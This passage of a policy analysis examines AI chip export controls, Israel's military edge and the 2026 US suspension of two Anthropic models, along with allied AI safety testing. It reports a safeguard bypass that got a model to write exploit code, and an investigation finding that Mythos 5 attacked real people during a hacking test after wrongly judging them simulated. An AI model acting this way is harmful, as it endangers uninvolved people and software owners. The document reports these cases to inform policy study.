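GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the evidence for both bounds. The Stanford team had called machines of 4,000–5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable without showing that they were. For instance, the team's estimate of how many sales it might take for sellers to lose track of a model ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO found that countries such as China could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. If 2,000 was the true lower bound in 1995, the gap between it and the design uses was 5,000 MTOPS, twice as large as the table shows, and the government was giving up a control that still worked. For the upper bound, the team had studied only American military uses. The study's principal author said that the government had too little data on how other countries used such machines.

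Officials did not follow the test closely either. They set the limit for Chinese and Russian military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level the study classed as uncontrollable, and could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. GAO testified to Congress in 2000 that the executive branch had still not specified which security interests the controls protected. The 2002 increase rested partly on a forecast that servers with 32 Itanium processors would soon be widely available. Only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a server, and GAO called the decision "analytically weak", as IT World Canada reported.

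The limits were also hard to enforce. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and paid an $8.5 million fine. American inspectors could check where a computer was but not what it was calculating, and China did not let them check at all. Buyers could also add processors after delivery or link many small machines together, although GAO received no evidence that any country of concern had done so to get around the limits.

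### The chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Commerce Department drew a new line, this time to slow China's military modernization. The main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The export controls apply to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The first rule covered only chips that also had a fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The Trump administration halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia designed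 to meet the new limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

MTOPS and TPP both measure how much arithmetic one machine can do, so they don't capture the total computing power of a buyer who links thousands of machines. Under the 2022 and 2023 rules, a chip's performance determined whether exporting it required a license, but nothing limited how many chips just below the threshold a buyer could acquire.

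### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration added a limit on the quantity of chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Iran, could expect refusal, and all the others had a cap. AGORA's copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets the cap at 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, which comes to 50,000 H100s.

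Israel was not among the eighteen. It had the same cap as Saudi Arabia, the UAE and every other country in the middle group, so the rule would have given it no advantage in computing power over any of them. Two Gulf states acting together would have had twice Israel's allowance.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed several ways to exceed the cap. A government that aligned its export controls with Washington's could double its cap. A company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, outside its country's allowance. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips per buyer each year needed no license and did not count toward the cap. Israel and its neighbors could all have used these routes. One standard barred approved companies from ties to "military end users", including joint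 research. If that phrase covered friendly armed forces, an Israeli company that worked with the Israeli army could not have qualified.

The rule also controlled the weights of closed models for the first time. A license application for a user based outside the eighteen allies would normally fail, so Israel could expect refusal here too. The control started at 10^26 training operations, which SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) puts at twice what Meta used to train its largest open-weight model. It never applied to published weights, and it exempted any closed model trained with less computing than was needed to match the best published model. If a developer published a model as good as one that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed American model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt.

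This provision put Goodman and colleagues' lower bound into regulation, and it would have adjusted automatically, without an annual review. But a Chinese company could have lifted the controls on American models by publishing a better one. The rule also had no equivalent of the upper bound, since it named no military task that needs 10^26 operations. No existing model met the threshold when the rule came out, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025).

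The US Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that the department promised a replacement but gave no date. By March 2026 the department was still preparing new rules and said it would not bring back the old one, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

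### Which military uses a chip limit could reach

The two-bound test can show whether a cap like this would have protected anything that matters to Israel's edge. The table lists three uses of computing power, measured in H100s. The second row is based on the Pentagon's peak use during the war with Iran and the same chip speeds as the earlier estimate for the Gulf orders.

| Military use | Chips needed | Effect of the Diffusion Rule's limits |
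|---|---|---|
| Steering a drone to its target | One small processor | None |
| Running a model at the Pentagon's peak rate | About 600 to 6,000 | Weak, because each buyer could import 1,700 a year without a license |
| Training a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days | About 29,000 | Some, although the cap of 50,000 left enough |

The last figure assumes that the chips run at 40% of capacity:

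10^26 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4) ≈ 29,000

Limits on chips mostly affect the training of large models. But a neighbor of Israel's that can download a Chinese open-weight model has little need to train one. Against such a buyer, the limits protect Israel's advantage in quantity but do little for its qualitative edge. A limit low enough to restrict the use of downloaded models would have to cover orders of a few hundred chips, which universities and hospitals also place.

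### Chip sales to China in 2026

The administration has meanwhile given permission for far larger quantities to go to China. In December 2025 President Trump authorized sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a share of the revenue going to the U.S. government. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing performance, which is over three times the 4,800 threshold. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who oversees export controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

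By the end of May 2026 the department had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is more than 17 times the Diffusion Rule's cap for Israel. But the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

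China itself was holding back much of the supply. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first H200s, under import licenses granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American allowance was up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers were taking over the home market. By 18 November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). So in late 2026 very few chips are going to China, although American policy allows a great many, and a count of licenses would badly overstate what China has received.

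### Smuggling, rented computing and Chinese chips

Smuggling matters more for critical uses that need few chips than for uses that need very many. Russia's Lancet drones depend on smuggled Nvidia processors, but each drone needs only one or two small ones. A country that wanted to train a leading model would have to smuggle tens of thousands of large chips and then hide the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know reliably where high-end chips are, and they suggest adding location checks to the chips' built-in software. One method, suggested in the Diffusion Rule for data centers, is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a secure server nearby. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the request, the chip must be within about 200 kilometers of the server. This check could show that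 a chip is still near Riyadh but, like the inspections of the 1990s, could not show whether it is sorting medical scans or satellite pictures.

Renting makes the count by country less useful still:

computing a country can use = chips at home − capacity rented to foreigners + capacity rented abroad

ByteDance and Tencent, for example, keep H200s outside mainland China that their engineers can presumably use over a network. Even the Diffusion Rule restricted rented computing only for training the most advanced models. It let approved companies rent out chips to run existing models, so a ministry in a middle-group country could have used far more computing than the country's cap. A supplier can cut off a customer more easily than it can repossess a chip, so renting appeals to Washington. Israel has less reason to like it, because in 2025 Microsoft suspended some of the services Israel was renting.

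Chinese chips set the lower bound on rivals' computing power that matters most in the long run. American controls also cover the tools and materials for making chips, and The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) says these controls are at least partly why Chinese chips are weak. After the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* put China's best chip four years behind American ones and its total computing capacity at about a tenth of America's. The controls seem to have worked on hardware, but they have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market, which Beijing's import limits now enlarge. Israel's neighbors make no advanced AI chips, so their lower bound depends on how many chips China can spare.

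### How fast a chip advantage grows or fades

Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the world's total stock will too. A country that started level with its rivals and then received no more chips would have this share of their computing power after t years:

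1 ÷ 2.5^t

That is 40% after one year and 16% after two. A chip supplier can therefore change the balance between two buyers much faster than an aircraft supplier can, because aircraft customers keep their fleets for decades. But the chips that the cut-off buyer already has can still do everything they did before. If the worry is a particular attack that those chips can already support, cutting off further supply comes too late to prevent it.

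At the same growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power is about two and a half years behind in hardware. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven or eight months, despite a tenfold American advantage in chips. Some of the difference between the hardware lag and the model lag may come from distillation, better methods, and how companies divide their chips between training and serving customers.

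### Is computing power the right thing to limit?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium. States that secured uranium could limit who built nuclear weapons, and they argue that chips now have similar strategic importance. Chips are also far easier to track than algorithms, data or intentions.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, reject the idea that danger rises with the computing power used to build a language model. They cite Ukrainian forces, which run models with millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of even the smallest language models, on Nvidia Jetson Orin processors. Each Orin has about a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200. They also cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Neither project needed a chip that the controls cover. Tencent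 and DeepSeek also trained leading language models on chips that complied with the controls.

Their second, political objection is that the US government never defined the "weaponization" it wanted to prevent, so nobody had to show that a threshold prevented it, and officials could trade the threshold away for commercial or diplomatic gain. The H200 decision, which included a share of the revenue for the government, fits this description well. GAO made much the same complaint about supercomputers in 2000. Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponization by what a system can do or what someone intends to do with it, and setting export thresholds using regularly updated tests of data, algorithms and computing together.

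Restricting AI systems by their capabilities would be better targeted than restricting chips, but harder to do. One proposed definition covers any system with an "objective immediate capability" to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, which would include most good coding models. Officials would also have to rely on capability tests, which are much less certain than the figures on a chip's data sheet.

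The comparison with uranium works best for tasks that need a great deal of computing, such as training a new leading model or running thousands of agents at once. It fails for drone guidance and target recognition, which need very little. Military AI in general has no minimum computing requirement comparable to the minimum quantity of fissile material needed for a bomb. To assess Israel's edge, an assessor would need to set a separate upper limit on computing for each military task and acknowledge that anyone can already buy more than many of those limits allow.

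### The case for selling widely

Some opponents of caps argue that sales protect the American lead better than limits do. The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, calls for worldwide adoption of American AI technology to "secure our continued technological dominance". Buyers who train their engineers and write their software for American chips find it expensive to change suppliers. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argued that the caps would damage the American position, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that they could push countries in the middle group toward other suppliers and open models. The Biden administration also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", but it disagreed with these critics about how many chips to sell and on what terms.

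The growth in computing power supports part of this argument. Without new chips, a buyer's relative position falls by more than half in a year, so it has good reason to keep its supplier friendly. But the buyer has to accept this dependence, and China has shown that a government can refuse chips it badly needs rather than rely on them. The Gulf states are more likely to accept it because they have no chip industry to protect.

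The Gulf states' dependence on American chips would give Washington influence over them, much as it has over the Saudi F-35s through spare parts, but it would not put Israel ahead. To do that through chips, the United States would have to refuse Gulf orders that it has already begun to approve, help Israel build data centers to match, or let Israel have each new generation of chips first. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) attributes much of the recent growth in capacity for running AI agents to newer chips. If a new chip can run three times as many agents as the last one, Israel could match 30,000 of its neighbors' older chips with 10,000 new ones until they got the new chips too. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues similarly advised the US government to get new machines to its own weapon designers well before foreign designers got them.

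## What keeping an edge does to safety cooperation among allies

If Israel gets each new chip or model first, other countries have to wait. Some of them are allies whose help the United States wants in finding out whether the models are safe. A critic of the whole idea of an edge could argue as follows:

1. A state that wants to keep an edge has to withhold its best AI from others.
2. States that want to cooperate on AI safety have to share models, test methods and reports of incidents.
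3. What a state would withhold to keep its edge is often what it would have to share for safety.
4. So the harder a state tries to keep an edge, the less it can cooperate on safety.

The argument got its first serious test in June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut off access to two American models for all foreigners, including those from America's closest allies.

### The order of 12 June 2026

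On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that use Anthropic's best models to find and repair flaws in important software. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

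Anthropic then received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June, requiring it to get a license before any foreign person could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter had not explained the security concern, and that one narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

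Anthropic later asked eight other models to produce the same demonstration, and all eight succeeded, including Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. If that result is right, the order denied allies an ability that their enemies could download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the administration maintained that the company had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

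Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all the organizations were American. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5.

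### Is using a model from abroad an export?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department notify a company by letter that it needs a license because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department often sends such letters about chips, but they normally cover specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

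Export law deals with things that cross a border or pass into foreign hands, and the weights of a hosted model do neither. Foreigners can use the model but don't receive the weights, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now.

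The government's best reply is that access lets foreign developers distill a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this weak, because the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can work backwards from it to something like its source code. The comparison isn't quite fair to the government, because working backwards from a program is slow and distillation has proved cheap. But distillation takes millions of the model's answers, so it would justify a limit on bulk use better than a ban that covers every foreign hospital. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

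The department issued the order without consulting other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees its export controls, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, a fighter sale to Saudi Arabia goes through the State Department and the Pentagon, involves talks with Israel and ends with a notice to Congress. Under the June procedure, one department could weaken an ally's defenses in a day without any legal duty to ask what the ally would lose.

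### What allied users lost

British hospitals, banks and government researchers lost Fable 5 without warning after building it into their work. The British government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

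Fable 5 was off for 19 days, or about a sixth of the time defenders might have to use a new model before attackers get something similar. This estimate is based on Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview. About four months passed after Anthropic restricted that model before an open-weight model could build exploits comparably well. ENISA lost much more time, since it didn't start testing Mythos 5 until September, about three months after the model's release. By then, anyone could download GLM-5.3.

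Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a state without its own frontier developers can use the best models only as long as another government allows it. That government can withdraw access within days and restore it selectively, which makes access a reward for political alignment. Attackers, meanwhile, keep their open-weight models and fraudulent accounts. A country can therefore be "denied the frontier for defence while facing near-frontier capability in offence".

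They do not think most states can escape by training frontier models of their own. The US and China control about 90% of the computing power behind such models, and on current trends a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They recommend cheaper kinds of independence:

| What a state can have of its own | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Data centers at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
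| Legal control of its data, and the power to audit AI systems | Modest |
| Models adapted to its language and needs | Under $10 million each |
| Its own testers and trained operators | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Israel could afford all of this, and so could its richer neighbors. Moonshot advises running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips, far fewer than the 35,000 that G42 may buy. Such a fallback would protect Israel against being cut off but would give it no edge, because anyone can have the same one.

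Britain is a capable state that has done most of this and is still exposed. Its largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is chiefly diplomatic because it depends on what Washington will promise, and they doubt that allies will believe such promises. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

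Something similar may be starting with AI. French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella called for AI sovereignty within a week of the order, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese ones. If they move to Chinese open-weight models, the order will have weakened American influence over how allies use AI, including how safely they use it.

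### Does an edge require withholding from allies?

The argument's opening premise is too broad. An edge over China requires keeping things from China, and Israel's edge requires keeping some things from its neighbors, but neither requires keeping them from Britain. In June the Commerce Department said it feared the models would reach hostile intelligence services. British hospitals lost access because the order covered every foreigner, and a narrower order would have let them keep it.

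A supplier that withholds AI models from its allies can even lose its edge over a rival. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control essential steps in making advanced chips, and argues that no export control regime for frontier AI can work without them. Governments that have lost access to American models have less reason to turn away Chinese customers on Washington's behalf.

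The premise does hold if the supplier also wants to be ahead of its allies, and in September there were signs that Washington did. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American bodies got it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no reason. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, so withholding Mythos 5.1 could have been Anthropic's own decision.

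Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until American officials had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior official explained that "they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, which would in effect give American defenders a head start over British ones.

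The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites The Telegraph. Woodward and Rogoyski had predicted that governments would reuse a power once they had shown they could use it, and the September request supports their prediction. But both restrictions ended within weeks, so allies have more reason to fear interruptions than a permanent ban, though interruptions can still do real harm when a lead lasts only months.

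The quarrel with Britain was also about the order of testing, a problem the two countries could easily have avoided by testing at the same time. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may give the government a model up to 30 days before release. If British testers start only when the Americans have finished, the model may already be on sale. If both teams test at once, American officials give up a head start of a few weeks over one ally and get a second opinion.

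### What safety testers actually share

Safety cooperation covers several activities, and most of them give nobody a new capability.

Sharing test methods is the least sensitive form of cooperation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In July 2026 it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives guidance on running automated tests. Its members have also run three joint exercises, the last on testing agents. UK AISI lists representatives of every member except the United States in that exercise, though its list may be incomplete.

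American officials still take part in the network. CAISI hosted its members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST says the center will keep working with them but will also "advocate for U.S. interests" there. Britain has made separate arrangements with Australia and Germany. No Middle Eastern state belongs to the network, so neither Israel nor its neighbors currently help write these methods.

Reports of incidents vary more. In July 2026, during a British hacking test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models did similar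 things. Every developer can learn from these findings, and they don't help anyone carry out an attack.

A report of a bypass, like Amazon's, describes both a fault and how to exploit it, so governments have good reason to handle it carefully. The June order may also have made people less willing to send such reports. A company may prefer to keep quiet if it knows that its warning could lead officials to shut down a partner's product worldwide, or that a rival's warning could do the same to its own product.

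The argument is strongest for access to unreleased models. A tester who gets to use a powerful hacking model before anyone else could also use it to find flaws in other countries' systems. This concern has grown as the British and American institutes have moved from "safety" towards "security", a shift that RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. The more a test resembles a weapons assessment, the less a government wants foreigners to run it. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 avoided this difficulty because the model was Chinese, so neither government was exposing its own country's technology.

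Yet the supplier loses something by excluding allied testers. If two teams look for a dangerous fault independently, and they find it with probabilities p and q, then:

chance that at least one team finds it = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p and q both at 60%, the chance rises from 60% to 84%. The gain is smaller if both teams use the same methods, so allies have a reason not to standardize everything. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by The Next Web, thinks the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the White House asked developers to hold back from the stronger team. Before the June order, testers from both governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards for Anthropic.

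Keeping an edge therefore conflicts with safety cooperation in fewer areas than the argument implies. The conflict is mainly over early access to models and over details that would help an attacker.

### Sharing among armed forces

Military alliances offer less public evidence. There appears to be no published arrangement for sharing frontier models within NATO, AUKUS (the defense pact between Australia, Britain and the US) or the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of those three countries, Canada and New Zealand). The US does openly offer advice. At a conference in September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said his office was helping NATO and Five Eyes partners avoid some of its own mistakes.

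The Pentagon's AI chief said US allies "don't have the resources that we do", nor the experience or the scale. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) cites the Pentagon's roughly $800 million in contracts with four AI companies, which no European defense ministry can match. Allies who learn military AI from the Pentagon will tend to buy the same systems from the same suppliers. This makes it easier for their forces to work together, but it also means that one faulty model could mislead several armies at once and one export order could disable their systems.

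Stanley's point about scale fits general-purpose models better than drones, where Ukraine has done well on a fraction of the money. But it suggests why the Pentagon might not see allies as competitors. If allies are as far behind as Stanley believes, the Pentagon would lose little by sharing more with them.

### Consultation and compensation for AI

Consultation and compensation help to protect Israel's edge in arms sales. Both could have counterparts for AI, but they would have to work differently.

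Consultation would have to be much quicker. Talks with Israel about a weapon have typically taken years, but the order against Fable 5 came only three days after its release. The governments would need to agree in advance when the supplier may suspend a model and which users would keep access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise supplier governments to publish their criteria and preserve access for allied cyber defenders and operators of essential services, even when they restrict everyone else.

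Anthropic and several partners have drafted a scale that could help allies judge how serious a bypass is. It measures how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. If the eight weaker models could do the same thing, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure. If allies had already agreed on the scale, they could at least have debated the score instead of learning about the order from a company's website.

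As for compensation, the United States could offer four things:

| Offer | Nearest counterpart in arms sales | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to a model | A promise of spare parts | The supplier can still switch the model off |
| Early use for defense | Delivery before the neighbors | Repairs may take longer than the head start |
| Shared evaluations | Talks about what the neighbor's weapon can do | The buyer may improve the model after the test |
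| Reserved compute | American equipment stored in Israel | New chips elsewhere make the reserve relatively smaller |

A guarantee of access depends on the supplier keeping its word, and Lutnick's June letter is an example of how a government phrases permission it may want to withdraw. The US could make the guarantee firmer by keeping a copy of the weights in a secure building in Israel. But the weights could then be stolen, and the US could no longer cut Israel off if it disliked how Israel used the model. An American government might reasonably refuse this arrangement, since it withholds even the F-35's software code from Israel.

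Early use for defense is easier to deliver, because Glasswing already works this way. Washington could give Israel's power companies and hospitals several months with a powerful hacking model before approving a neighbor's access to it. The offer would suit other allies equally well. It would strengthen Israel without making its neighbors less secure, as long as Israel used the model only to repair its own systems, but outsiders could not easily confirm that it did.

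Shared evaluations would help even more with trust, since Israel cannot see the Pentagon's detailed criteria for judging its edge. American and Israeli testers could run the same tasks on the version of an AI model that a Gulf state wants to buy, and review the results together. Unlike extra weapons, test results add nothing to anyone's arsenal, although Israel may learn from them which of its systems need repair.

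Reserved compute would be a contractual right to a certain amount of computing in a crisis. At the slower of the two speeds assumed earlier, about 2,300 GB300 chips could have handled the Pentagon's busiest day in the war with Iran. At 2 kilowatts each, they would draw 4.6 megawatts, close to what Isambard-AI uses, so a reserve of that size is realistic. But at current growth rates, a fixed number of chips would lose more than half its share of the world's computing power within a year. Israel should therefore ask for a share of its neighbors' purchases, or for regular replacement of the chips, rather than a fixed number. It should also ask for the chips to be on its own territory, since a reserve in an American data center is another kind of access that Washington can revoke.

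### Two kinds of secrecy

The United States keeps secret the reasoning behind each QME finding, but anyone can read the legal standard that officials apply.

For AI models, outsiders do not know the standard itself. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had not published the document, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. An ally can read in the June executive order that developers may submit models before release and that the government will help choose "trusted partners" for early access, but it cannot read how a model fails the test or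 how a country becomes trusted.

There are reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers tune models to public benchmarks and attackers could use a published list of worrying abilities to decide what to try. Those reasons do not extend to who decides, how long a review lasts or when allies get the results. The QME law shows that a government can publish such details while classifying the rest.

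The framework is also less voluntary than its name suggests. Kessler told the House committee that his bureau can restrict the models of any company that ignores the process, and that the companies know it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making policy through private letters to individual companies. Such letters are worse for an ally than a harsh public rule, which the ally could at least plan around.

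### Time for caution, or a reason to race

Supporters of an edge can argue that it makes AI safer. A developer that is well ahead can spend a month looking for faults and still release first, while one that is level with a rival falls behind if it stops to test. Scharre's case for extending the American lead also depends on using the extra time. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is a good example, since the company kept its best model off the market while partners repaired thousands of flaws.

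The best reply is that a lead provides time for caution only if the leader is willing to use it up. Suppose the supplier is six months ahead of the best open-weight models, which any of Israel's neighbors can download, and has promised Israel a lead of four months over those neighbors. Then:

time left for testing = supplier's lead − lead promised to Israel = 6 − 4 = 2 months

The 30-day American review fits into that, and a British one would too. If the promise is six months, there is no time for testing. A government that measures success by the size of the lead will see every month of testing as a loss.

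The followers' reaction makes matters worse. If Chinese developers feel threatened and cut testing from three months to one, they release two months sooner. The supplier's lead then falls to four months, which leaves it no time for testing, and both sides release models with fewer checks. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy since 2022 has both pushed the country's own companies towards human-level AI and tried to slow China down. Both give a rival reasons to hurry. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* recommends the planned talks between the two governments as a way out of this cycle.

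Events in 2026 partly support both sides. The administration did use some of its lead for a pre-release review. But according to Chatham House, the administration fears losing its edge over China and would not accept the global pause in AI development that Anthropic called for again in June. In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. If they are right, any lead will be short whatever Washington does, and Washington should use that time for testing.

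Washington could promise to give Israel each new American model before its neighbors, as it has usually done with aircraft. This would damage safety cooperation less than promising a lead of a set number of months, because a longer safety review would delay Israel and its neighbors equally and Israel would still be first. Israel would lose some of its lead over neighbors that use Chinese models, but no American promise can prevent that.

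### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed that countries agree on rules for all advanced AI, regardless of who is ahead. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the government was preparing a call for international regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham made that call on 30 November in a speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

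None of these aims requires states to be equally capable. The United States could sign and remain ahead of China, and Israel could keep its edge, just as rival airlines report accidents without sharing their aircraft. Disclosing incidents would put the leading state at some disadvantage, because a report that a model broke into another company's systems also reveals that the model is capable of it, but such news tends to get out anyway.

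Independent checks would be harder to agree on, because a government that hesitated in September to let British testers see American models first is unlikely to welcome inspectors chosen by the whole G20. A compact could instead let each country's institute test that country's models by common methods, publish the results and invite allies to repeat some of the tests. NAAIMES has already done much of the work on methods, but China is not a member, so it would have to accept methods that others wrote or negotiate new ones.

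So far the compact is a proposal with no agreed text and no means of enforcement. The choice of the G20 as its forum also matters to Israel, because Saudi Arabia, the buyer of the F-35s, is a member and Israel is not. Unless Britain invites others, Saudi Arabia will help write the rules on disclosure and checks, and Israel will have to rely on its allies to speak for it.
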